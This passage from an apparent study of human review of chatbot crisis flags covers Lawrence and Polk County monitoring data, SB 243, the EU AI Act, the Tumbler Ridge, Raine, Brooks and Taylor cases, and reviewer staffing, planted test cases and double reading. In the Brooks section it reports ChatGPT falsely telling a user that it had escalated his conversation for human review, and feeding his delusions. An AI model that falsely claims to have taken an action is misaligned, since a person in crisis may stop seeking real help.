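The best figures on false alarms come from school district records in Lawrence, Kansas, which the Associated Press (2025) obtained for *Students Have Been Called to the Office*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused more than 200 of those false alarms. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

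These figures give a precision of slightly over one third, far higher than the 8% in the earlier invented queue, as one would expect if Gaggle's reviewers had already removed many harmless flags. But the alerts covered nudity, drugs and violence as well as suicide, so the precision for crisis signals alone could be quite different. School officials also decided what counted as a non-issue, and they may have wrongly dismissed some students who needed help.

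At about four alerts a day, a district could read each one properly. A false alarm mostly affects the student, who may only have to explain a short story to the head teacher, but the consequences can be much more serious. The Associated Press reported that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of a student being taken to hospital for an involuntary psychiatric examination. Some of those examinations may have saved lives, but the count alone doesn't show how many were necessary.

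The Lawrence records list only the students whom the software and Gaggle's reviewers found, so they cannot be used to count misses. In the Common Sense Media test, every conversation should have produced an alert, so the testers could count misses, but they could not measure how often OpenAI alerts parents for no reason.

An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, published in 2023 by Ayer and colleagues at the research institute RAND, drew on interviews with school staff and others who dealt with these tools. Some described students in danger whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but the researchers found hardly any evidence on how accurate the tools were or whether they reduced suicide. The Lawrence figures are better evidence than anecdotes, but they cover only one district and one of the two kinds of error.

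### What the law requires of human review

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs. A company may offer one only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol on its website.

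The law as enacted does not require anyone to read a conversation. A company could comply by showing an automatic helpline banner and have no reviewers, so compliance is not evidence that a person reviews conversations. The legislators' choice may still be sensible, since a banner appears immediately and a poorly staffed review team might add little.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, more users may have been in crisis, the detector may have improved, or the company may have lowered its threshold. Reports would be more useful if they included the results of checking a random sample of conversations.

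Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and override the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

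Article 14 probably doesn't apply to most crisis review. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts emergency calls or detects cheating in exams, but not software that looks for signs of suicide in chats. A therapy chatbot could still fall under the article if it counts as a medical device. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027.

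Even where Article 14 applies, making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. In Skitka's experiment, a briefing on the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, but not the number of events they missed. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for other systems, and it sets no minimum hit rate for reviewers.

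## Single cases and reviewers' own accounts

Lawsuits and leaks reveal more about how chatbot companies handled particular warnings than anything the companies publish. They cover few cases, nearly all of which ended badly, but they help show whether reviewers missed the danger or something else went wrong.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, and five students and an educational assistant at her former school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its software flagged her conversations.

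About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police about a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some employees recommended it, but the company's leaders decided against it. Christian (2026), in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, noted that an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute this. The people who read the chats had therefore noticed the warning signs, and the disagreement was about what to do next.

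OpenAI's stated reason was that the account fell below its threshold for contacting the police. News outlets quote that threshold differently. The Decoder gives it as "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives it as "credible or imminent plan". A believable plan with no date would go to the police under the second version but not the first.

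Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. If the rule also required a threat to be imminent, the investigators and the leaders could have agreed that she was dangerous but disagreed about whether to alert the police. The attack was eight months away, so in a narrow sense it was not imminent. Such a rule is weak because a person can seriously intend an attack for months before carrying it out.

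The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints from September 2026 alleging that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the original decision. In his quoted statement, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a report. If they had, the people who recognised the danger did not have the final say, and more attentive reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

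After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting, so no reviewer could have connected her later chats with the earlier ones. A ban may stop a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack, but it can also leave the company unable to see what they do next.

The local police had information that OpenAI's staff probably lacked. They had visited her home over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026). A report from OpenAI might have prompted another visit. But officers who already knew about her might have seen no grounds to do more, so nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

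OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. About two weeks after the shooting, the company said it would have reported the messages to the police under its changed policy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It is easy to write a rule that catches a case once its outcome is known, so to judge the new policy, outsiders would need to know how many other people OpenAI reports to the police under it and how many of them were dangerous.

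### Adam Raine

Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI. According to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that the company's systems flagged several of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened.

It may not have been anyone's job to respond to self-harm flags. OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching for self-harm in the period that Khaleej Times described. After the lawsuit, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, but for users who might harm themselves it described automatic referrals to helplines. A self-harm flag in April 2025 was therefore probably stored in a database without any reviewer seeing it.

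Several flags on one account would have given a reviewer more evidence than any single message. But the lawsuit gives only the parents' side, and the flags don't show how a reviewer would have interpreted the conversations.

OpenAI's response was more about the chatbot than about the lack of human reviewers. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The chatbot may therefore be least reliable in long conversations, which are also the hardest for a person to review.

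The company later added people to the process when it began sending parents alerts that reviewers check, in September 2025. That month, Altman said it might be "very reasonable" to notify the authorities when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the company cannot reach the parents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*.

### Allan Brooks

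Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral, believed for a time that people at OpenAI were going to read his conversation. Once he realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, he tried to report it. ChatGPT told him it would escalate the conversation immediately, and later that it had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

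When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation had set off an automatic flag and that it would also trigger one manually, Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full conversation, knew from his four years at the company that ChatGPT had no way to request a human review. He still found its claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether this had changed, and the company confirmed that it had not.

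A false promise like this could be worse than no reply, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks kept looking, and wrote to OpenAI's support team describing the psychological harm and quoting parts of the conversation. Adler found that the replies offered advice on matters such as personalisation settings, and support staff did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team.

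These emails are the most likely example of inattention in the three cases, because Brooks had described the problem plainly. But support staff mostly deal with accounts and settings, and may not have been trained to recognise a crisis. It is also unclear from the replies whether someone read the emails carelessly, misunderstood them or sent a standard answer without reading them.

Brooks's case may not have been unusual. CCDH, a campaign group, reported 20 harmful ChatGPT replies to OpenAI and received one response, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone at OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports without answering, though, and the group was reporting the chatbot's behaviour rather than a person in danger.

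Software might have flagged Brooks's conversation sooner. Adler said OpenAI had classifiers that could detect how excessively ChatGPT was agreeing with Brooks, but that their results were "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether OpenAI was using such classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

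Even with a flag, a reviewer would have had to rely on extracts or a summary. The conversation ran to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

### Where each warning stopped

Nolan also described the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. One day in April 2025, Taylor told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and meant to provoke the police into shooting him. His father called the police that day after an altercation, hoping they would take Taylor for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

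The table sorts the warnings in all four cases by what seems to have happened to them.

| Warning | Did a person read it at the time? | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Yes | Leaders judged it below the threshold for the police |
| Van Rootselaar's second account | Apparently not | OpenAI did not know about the account |
| Raine's messages | Probably not | Software flagged them, but OpenAI had no known team reading such flags |
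| Brooks's conversation | Probably not | ChatGPT only pretended to escalate it |
| Brooks's emails | Perhaps | Support staff did not pass them on |
| Taylor's last messages | Unknown | He died the same day |

Brooks's emails are the only case that may show a failure of attention, in which someone had the warning on screen and did not take it in. In the other cases, the problem was more likely a strict threshold, an account nobody had connected to a banned user, a missing review process or a lack of time.

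Taylor's case also shows that recognising a crisis quickly may not be enough. A reviewer who saw his messages within the hour might have called the police, which would have caused the confrontation he was trying to provoke. The reviewer could have helped by telling the officers what Taylor had written, but only if they found out before they met him.

These cases do not show that inattention is rare, because inattention is much less likely than disagreement to become public. Journalists learned about the debate over Van Rootselaar because about a dozen people took part and some later talked. A reviewer who skims a flagged conversation and dismisses it after 20 seconds may not remember it the next day. In the company's records, the dismissal could look the same as a careful decision that the user was harmless.

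### What the work is like

Few people who review chats for OpenAI have described the work publicly. The Pulitzer Center article about OpenAI's overwhelmed team begins with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Kwon, who manages OpenAI's investigators, told Bond that some of their decisions could stay with them for life. He said this while defending the company against lawsuits, but his claim is plausible. A reviewer may dismiss a threat and later see the user's name in the news, or report a harmless person and send armed police to that person's home.

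People who did a related job have given more testimony. From late 2021, workers in Kenya labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. The text included graphic accounts of murder and suicide, according to Gizmodo's *‘That Was Torture;’ OpenAI Reportedly Relied on Low-Paid Kenyan Laborers*. Workers said the job had left them "mentally scarred", according to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*. Sama said workers could see therapists individually or in groups, but those who spoke to Time magazine said they could only get group sessions.

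These workers were helping to build a filter, so they did not have to decide whether to call the police or a parent. Their accounts suggest that reading such material can be harmful even without that responsibility. But they may have read far more graphic text per hour than a crisis reviewer does, since most of a reviewer's flags can turn out to be homework, fiction or jokes.

Distress does not necessarily make someone worse at finding crises. A reviewer who grows numb might want stronger evidence before escalating a conversation, and one who becomes anxious might escalate too readily. The OpenAI employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar were evidently not too numb to recognise a threat, but the case became known because staff were alarmed, so it can't show how often others felt no alarm.

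A company could retest reviewers after a year to see whether their judgments had shifted, but the most distressed ones might have quit by then. It would also need to compare the early results of reviewers who stayed with those of reviewers who left.

### Which cases become public

Bond reported that people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before the new Tumbler Ridge complaints in September 2026. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT alone. The lawsuits are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of the crises that reviewers might see, because families rarely sue unless something terrible has happened.

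Successes are much harder to find than failures. When parents receive an alert and get their teenager help in time, the family has no reason to go to court and may prefer to keep the matter private. Christian wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear whether OpenAI's scanning had ever stopped a violent crime. Even an excellent review team would look bad if outsiders knew only about its failures.

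Some failures also stay hidden. A family may never open a dead relative's chat history, or may find suicidal messages and decide not to publish them. The public cases therefore cannot establish the hit rate, or even whether the true rate is higher or lower than it appears.

Lawsuits also present one side. A complaint quoted by Bond alleges "on information and belief" that the head of global affairs or someone under him made the decision about Van Rootselaar. The phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but do not know it first-hand.

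Several lawsuits making the same claim may not provide independent evidence either. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province's lawsuit alleges Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, citing the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper report and the province's claim may therefore rest on the memories of the same few people.

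OpenAI has an equally strong interest in how the public sees the case, and it controls most of the records. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it."

### How plain the signal was

A warning looks clearer to people who know what happened next, an effect called hindsight bias. After a school shooting, a conversation about guns reads like a plan, but a reviewer who saw it beforehand had to distinguish it from many others by people who never hurt anyone.

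Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts over violent conversations, and 10 of those users later attack someone. Suppose also that reviewers recommend a police report for 8 of the 10 attackers and for 2% of the other users. Someone who learned about one of those eight recommendations after an attack would see that the reviewers were right and the company's leaders had ignored them. But the leaders would have received about 208 recommendations, and only about one in 26 would have been right.

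This could still be a good reason to make all 208 reports. A community might accept 200 unnecessary police visits for a chance to stop eight attacks, but it might not if the visits often went badly. The decision depends on how many people reviewers wanted to report and what happened to the rest, which a single attacker's transcript doesn't show.

Hindsight is less of a problem in the Tumbler Ridge case than in most, because employees argued for a report months before anyone knew the outcome. But they described their concerns to the newspaper after the shooting, when they might have remembered being more certain than they had been. Messages they wrote to one another in June 2025 would be better evidence.

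In December 2026 a US judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations, according to The Canadian Press (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The News International reported that the judge also ordered the removal of most redactions (*OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

The release should show how specific she was about targets, weapons and dates. To test the original decision more fairly, researchers could disguise her conversations, mix them with those of other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content, and ask trained reviewers which ones they would report. The researchers would need OpenAI's help to get the other conversations, and reviewers who had followed the news might still recognise hers.

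## Workload: queues, breaks, test cases and second readers

A company can give its reviewers more time by putting more people on duty. It can also schedule breaks, add test cases to the queue or have two people read the same conversation, but all of these take reviewing hours.

### How many people a queue needs

The hypothetical classifier from the chapter on theory flags 10,890 conversations, of which 900 are real crises. If it flags that many every day and each takes two minutes to read, reviewers would need 363 hours a day, which means about 15 people reading at all times.

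In practice, 15 reviewers would not be enough, because they would have to read flags every minute of every shift. If reviewers spend 70% of their time on flags and the rest on breaks, notes and talking to colleagues, the company needs about 22 people on duty at all times. Filling 22 positions for 168 hours a week takes about 92 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

Flags also arrive unevenly. The table assumes that traffic runs at twice the daily average for three hours each evening, while the daily total stays the same. Reviewers take flags in order of arrival and start the evening with an empty queue.

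| | 15 on duty | 22 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the team can read in an hour | 450 | 660 |
| Wait for a new flag after one busy hour | 61 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Wait after three busy hours | 183 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog afterwards | More than 22 hours | Less than 3 hours |

The team of 22 meets a one-hour target for about the first two and a half hours of the evening. The team of 15 starts missing it after one hour and is still behind when the next evening's rush begins. To keep up during the rush, its members would have to read each flag in one minute instead of two, and airport screeners' hit rates fell when they worked at high speed.

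The company could avoid much of this without paying for more hours by scheduling 43 reviewers for the three busy hours and 18 or 19 for the rest of the day. But few people want a three-hour shift, so a real rota would probably leave some reviewers idle in the afternoon.

### Making crises seem less rare

If rarity makes reviewers miss crises, adding known examples of crises to their work might help. In their 2007 luggage experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets.

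In an experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of bags, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. At ten points they got a burst of 40 extra bags, half of them with a target, and learned whether they had judged each one correctly. They then missed no more targets in the 2% stretches than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a target. Two later studies, one of people who screen cells for cervical cancer and one of newly trained airport officers, found that bursts improved d′ as well.

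The bursts added 40% to the work. Their effect also fades within a few dozen items, so the effect of a single burst at the start of a shift would not last until the end. A few dozen conversations at two minutes each would take an hour or more, but how quickly the effect fades might depend on time rather than on the number of items.

The examples also have to resemble what people are looking for. In the 2007 experiments, frequent examples of one tool helped people find a rarer tool, but putting a water bottle in 44% of bags didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Practice on suicidal messages might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice someone planning an attack.

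Chen and Howe compared double reading with a steady supply of extra images that always contained a target, keeping the amount of work equal. In double reading, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on the extra images, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers knew why the extra images were there and got feedback on them.

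People probably found more of the real targets with this method. But in the more realistic of the two experiments, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. Each experiment had only 14 initial searchers, so either could have missed a modest improvement in d′. A crisis team might also accept more false alarms than a clinic would in exchange for finding more targets, if a false alarm only means that a senior colleague reads the conversation.

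In the invented queue, 8.3% of flags are real crises. Adding 10% more flags, all planted crises, would raise the share of crises, real or planted, to 16.6% (1,989 of 11,979 flags). A reviewer who treated planted and real crises alike would need less than half as much evidence before escalating. For a reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a hit rate of 80%, signal detection theory predicts that the hit rate would rise to about 87%. Each day, the team would find about 59 more real crises, raise about 137 more false alarms and spend 36 more hours reading. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since people adjust less than the theory predicts.

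Chen and Howe's searchers said yes more readily when targets were planted, even though they knew about the planting. Planted cases don't show how common real crises are, so a reviewer who cares only about real people has no logical reason to flag conversations more readily because of them.

Feedback on ordinary flags could instead make reviewers less willing to report a crisis. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) didn't change consistently. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly tells people that they were right to say no. The studies with and without feedback differed in other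 ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Occasional summaries didn't reliably increase the shift, though the evidence on them comes from a single publication. Still, a company might do better to give immediate feedback on planted crises and only occasional summaries on the rest.

Falsely telling people that they had missed cancers also reduced misses but raised false alarms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). For a crisis team, this would mean telling reviewers that they had overlooked a suicidal person who did not exist. That would be cruel, and once reviewers found out, they would have little reason to trust honest feedback.

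Another method takes much less work and needs no planted cases. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss targets when they were rare, in three experiments with about 40 adults each. A reviewer could similarly highlight the most worrying message in each conversation before deciding what to do. Applying the result to text is an inference, but the step would take only a few seconds and would be hard to do without reading the conversation.

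### Planted test cases

Planted cases can also measure how well people detect real ones. Airports use fictional threats for both purposes, in a system called threat image projection. Many countries require it, and the results help airports identify officers who miss too much, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends something similar for people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The organisation would plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output, and a supervisor who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The paper does not test this policy.

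Missing one planted test case would be a poor reason to intervene with a crisis reviewer. If the company added test cases equal to 10% of the real flags, a reviewer would see about 15 of them in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who consistently catches 80% of test cases would still miss at least one on about 96% of shifts. A month of results would measure that reviewer's catch rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to detect a lasting decline but not to show whether the reviewer is tired on a given day.

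Measuring the whole team takes far fewer cases. If the company added planted test cases equal to 1% of its flags, or 109 a day, a month's results would be enough to estimate the team's hit rate on such cases to within about 1.4 percentage points. Reading the planted cases would take less than four hours a day in total.

Keeping the tests secret would be harder than in mammography. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising a planted case, but only 100 cases were planted over nine months. A crisis team that added test cases equal to 10% of its real flags would need 1,089 a day. It would have to reuse them or generate them with a language model, and reviewers might soon notice familiar phrases or users who talk only about the crisis. A believable case also needs some ordinary material, such as a homework question before the message that reveals the crisis.

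Disguised versions of old conversations would be more realistic test cases, but they would expose people's worst moments to more readers. The company should at least ask those people for permission, and perhaps few would agree.

Reviewers who learn to spot the test cases could score well while missing real crises. Mitchell and colleagues mention a related danger, Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people try to do well on it. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A reviewer who fears a bad score might escalate every sad message.

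The company also has to prevent a test from setting off a real alert. WBUR (2011) reported that radiologists who found cancer in one of the planted scans learned at once that the patient wasn't real, so that they wouldn't waste time trying to reach her doctor. Review software could also reveal a test case as soon as the reviewer escalates it.

If 10% of cases were planted and the hit rate were 87%, nearly half of all escalations would be tests. Reviewers might then stop writing careful notes for the colleague who takes over, because the next case could easily be another test. This is a good reason to plant fewer cases, even though planting 1% would barely change the prevalence.

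### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that a rest restored detection, but the studies of mammography and airport screening often found little decline for a break to reverse. The case for breaks therefore depends partly on how closely crisis review resembles a laboratory vigilance task. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review, concludes that monotonous, continuous work requires the most frequent rest. Crisis review is continuous if the queue never empties, but the conversations may be far from monotonous.

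Researchers disagree about whether people need rest or only a change of task. Ariga and Lleras found in 2011 that performance declined over a long watch unless people twice switched briefly to another task. They argued that people lose hold of a goal that never changes, and that briefly dropping the goal renews it. Helton and Russell compared rest with other kinds of interruption in 2015 and 2017 and concluded that rest was best, which fits the resource depletion theory.

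A reviewer could recover by spending a few minutes on e-mail if Ariga and Lleras are right, but should take a complete break from work if Helton and Russell are. Switching a reviewer from suicidal chats to violent ones would probably help little on either view, because the two tasks are so similar.

The benefit of a break may also be brief. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, another review, recommends a break after every two hours of work, but cites two studies in which attention improved only for the first half-hour afterwards. If reviewers are similar, breaks every two hours would leave them without this benefit most of the time. A ten-minute break after every half-hour of reading would keep them within that half-hour, but take up a quarter of the shift.

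The team of 22 would have just enough time for this, since its members spend only 70% of their time on flags. However, they would have to take the time as real breaks, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes watching an empty queue for the next flag is not resting.

Trials in other workplaces suggest that breaks also reduce tiredness and distress. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised study in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation felt less tired afterwards. Driving examiners who took breaks between tests ended the day less distressed and more energetic. These results concern how people felt and don't show whether breaks help them notice more. But reviewers read accounts of self-harm and violence, so reducing their distress would be worthwhile even if they caught no more crises.

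### Why a second reader doesn't cut misses to 4%

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of crises would miss only 4% together if their errors were independent. Suppose instead that 10% of crises are too veiled for any reviewer to recognise, and that each reviewer misses another 10% at random. Each would still miss 20%, but together they would miss 11%, and a third reader would reduce this only to 10%.

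In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe tested whether misses are random by showing people each display twice. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the first miss rate multiplied by the second. This held almost exactly when people looked for a clearly visible T among Ls. When the letters varied in contrast and the background was noisy, people tended to miss some of the same targets again, especially faint ones. In a later experiment by Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), people missed 17.8% of low-contrast targets both times, compared with 4.8% of other targets.

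In these experiments the same person looked twice, and two different people may be less likely to miss the same things. But the pattern suggests that a second reviewer will help most with plain messages that the first one skimmed past, and least with veiled ones.

Mammography shows a similar limit on how much a second reader helps. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covers 28,636 women, double reading found 148 of 156 cancers and single reading found 137. Double reading therefore cut the miss rate from 12% to 5%, but the rate would have fallen to 1.5% if the two readers' errors had been independent. Some of the gap may come from cases where one reader saw the cancer but the final decision went the other way.

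Each extra cancer took about 2,600 extra readings. A second reading would be more productive in the invented queue, because crises there are much more common. One reviewer with a hit rate of 80% misses 180 of the 900 crises. If a second reviewer caught 58% of these, the same share as in the mammography study, the team would find about 104 more crises, and each would take three and a half hours of extra reading. Lowering the classifier's threshold took about 21 hours for each extra crisis, even assuming that reviewers did not get worse.

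Laboratory experiments differ on how much a second searcher helps. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments a second searcher barely helped, because both tended to miss the same targets. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, found a much larger benefit when untrained people searched mammograms, 2% of which showed cancer. No pair missed a cancer when its members worked in separate rooms and a yes from either counted as a detection. But the cancer was fairly easy to recognise, and people could correct responses they had made by accident.

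The pairs in separate rooms did better mainly because a yes from either reader was enough, which is a more lenient criterion. Pairs who sat together and had to agree became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. A crisis team could combine the two methods by having reviewers read separately and then discuss the conversations they disagree on.

### Two readers who each try less hard

Reviewers who know that someone else will read the same conversation may take less care. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone.

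In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automated system either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. When partners expected only a team score, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

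If loafing affected reviewers to the same degree, two people who would each catch 80% of crises alone would each catch 60% when paired. Even if their errors were independent, together they would catch 84%, only four points more than one person working alone, for twice the reading.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found no loafing when people searched images one after the other without seeing their partner's marks. People working alone found 40% of the rare targets. Pairs found 71%, more than the 65% expected from two independent people with the solo hit rate, but each member of a pair also did slightly better on average than people working alone. At those higher individual hit rates, independent errors would give 73%, so partners' misses seem to have been nearly independent.

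In Cymek's second experiment, the second searchers saw marks that appeared to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first searchers spent 8.9. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the task, the second searchers found an average of 3.1 of 9 targets, compared with 4.0 for the first searchers. That difference was not statistically significant, with about 19 people in each group, but the shorter search is a reason to hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided.

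A company can also show each reviewer their own results, for example on planted cases. These two precautions add little work compared with the second reading, which would raise the number of people on duty from 22 to about 43.

### Giving risky flags more attention

A company that can't afford to have every conversation read twice could reserve second readings for the riskiest ones. A Swedish mammography trial tested this idea with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

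In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with the software and 73.8% without it, and the software group had no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the software reduced reading by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant.

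The trial is strong evidence that a team can read less without finding fewer cancers. It's weaker evidence for the routing itself, because the radiologists also saw the software's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas, which might have helped them find the extra cancers.

The result applies only partly to crisis review. In the trial, a radiologist looked at every low-risk mammogram, but a large chatbot company leaves nearly all unflagged conversations unread. The trial therefore supports giving some flags one reader and others two, but not leaving conversations unread.

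A high score may also mean something different in a conversation. If high scores mostly go to explicit messages, second readers will see the flags that a single reviewer was least likely to misjudge.

In the invented queue, suppose the highest-scoring tenth of flags, 1,089 a day, contains half of the 900 crises. Reading those flags a second time would take 36 hours.

| Which 1,089 flags get a second reading | Crises the first reviewers missed | Extra crises found | Reading time for each |
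|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 18 | 10 | 3.5 hours |
| The highest scores, if first reviewers miss 20% | 90 | 52 | 42 minutes |
| The highest scores, if first reviewers miss 5% | 23 | 13 | 2.8 hours |

In the last case, routing by risk is only slightly better than choosing flags at random, and second readings might help more on flags with mid-range scores. The company could find out by having two people read a random sample of flags at every score for a few weeks, and checking where the second reader catches the most crises that the first missed.

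Scores can also determine which flags reviewers read first. On the busy evening, even the team of 15 could start on each high-scoring flag within minutes. But by the end of the rush, the other flags, which include half of the crises, would wait more than three hours. A one-hour limit on waits wouldn't solve this, because the team could only meet it by reading faster or calling in more people.

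## Interface: what the reviewer sees

Daniel is an invented 17-year-old who uses a chatbot for schoolwork. Over 12 days, he and the chatbot exchange 240 messages in one conversation, nearly all of them about a history essay and chemistry homework. On day 2, he writes that everyone would have an easier week if they didn't have to chase him. On day 6, he asks for help wording a message that offers his guitar to his cousin "for keeps". On day 11, he wants to finish the essay that night because he doesn't want to leave anything undone.

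Each remark has an innocent explanation, since teenagers complain, give up instruments and rush to meet deadlines. Together they are more worrying, because they could come from someone who feels like a burden and is putting his affairs in order. Suppose Daniel is suicidal, and the classifier flags only the third remark. The company could show that flag to a reviewer in at least four ways.

### Four screens for one conversation

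If each message averages 75 words, the conversation is 18,000 words long. The reading times below assume 250 words a minute.

| What the screen shows | Reading time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 72 minutes | Skimming past the remarks |
| Flagged message alone | A few seconds | Dismissing it as a comment about an essay |
| Flagged message with three messages on either side | 2 minutes | Dismissing it more confidently, because the nearby messages are also about the essay |
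| Machine summary with links to the source lines | 3 minutes | Trusting a summary that omits a remark, or that makes harmless remarks look like a pattern |

The full transcript is the only screen certain to contain all three remarks. But a reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag has time to read less than 3% of it, and would probably scroll through the chemistry looking for alarming words, which Daniel doesn't use.

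Showing the flagged message alone works best when the message is explicit, but it can cause false alarms because a song lyric or a line from a short story may look like a confession. Showing a few surrounding messages would usually prevent that mistake, but it doesn't help with Daniel. He and the chatbot exchange about 20 messages a day, so the guitar message is about 100 messages before the flagged one.

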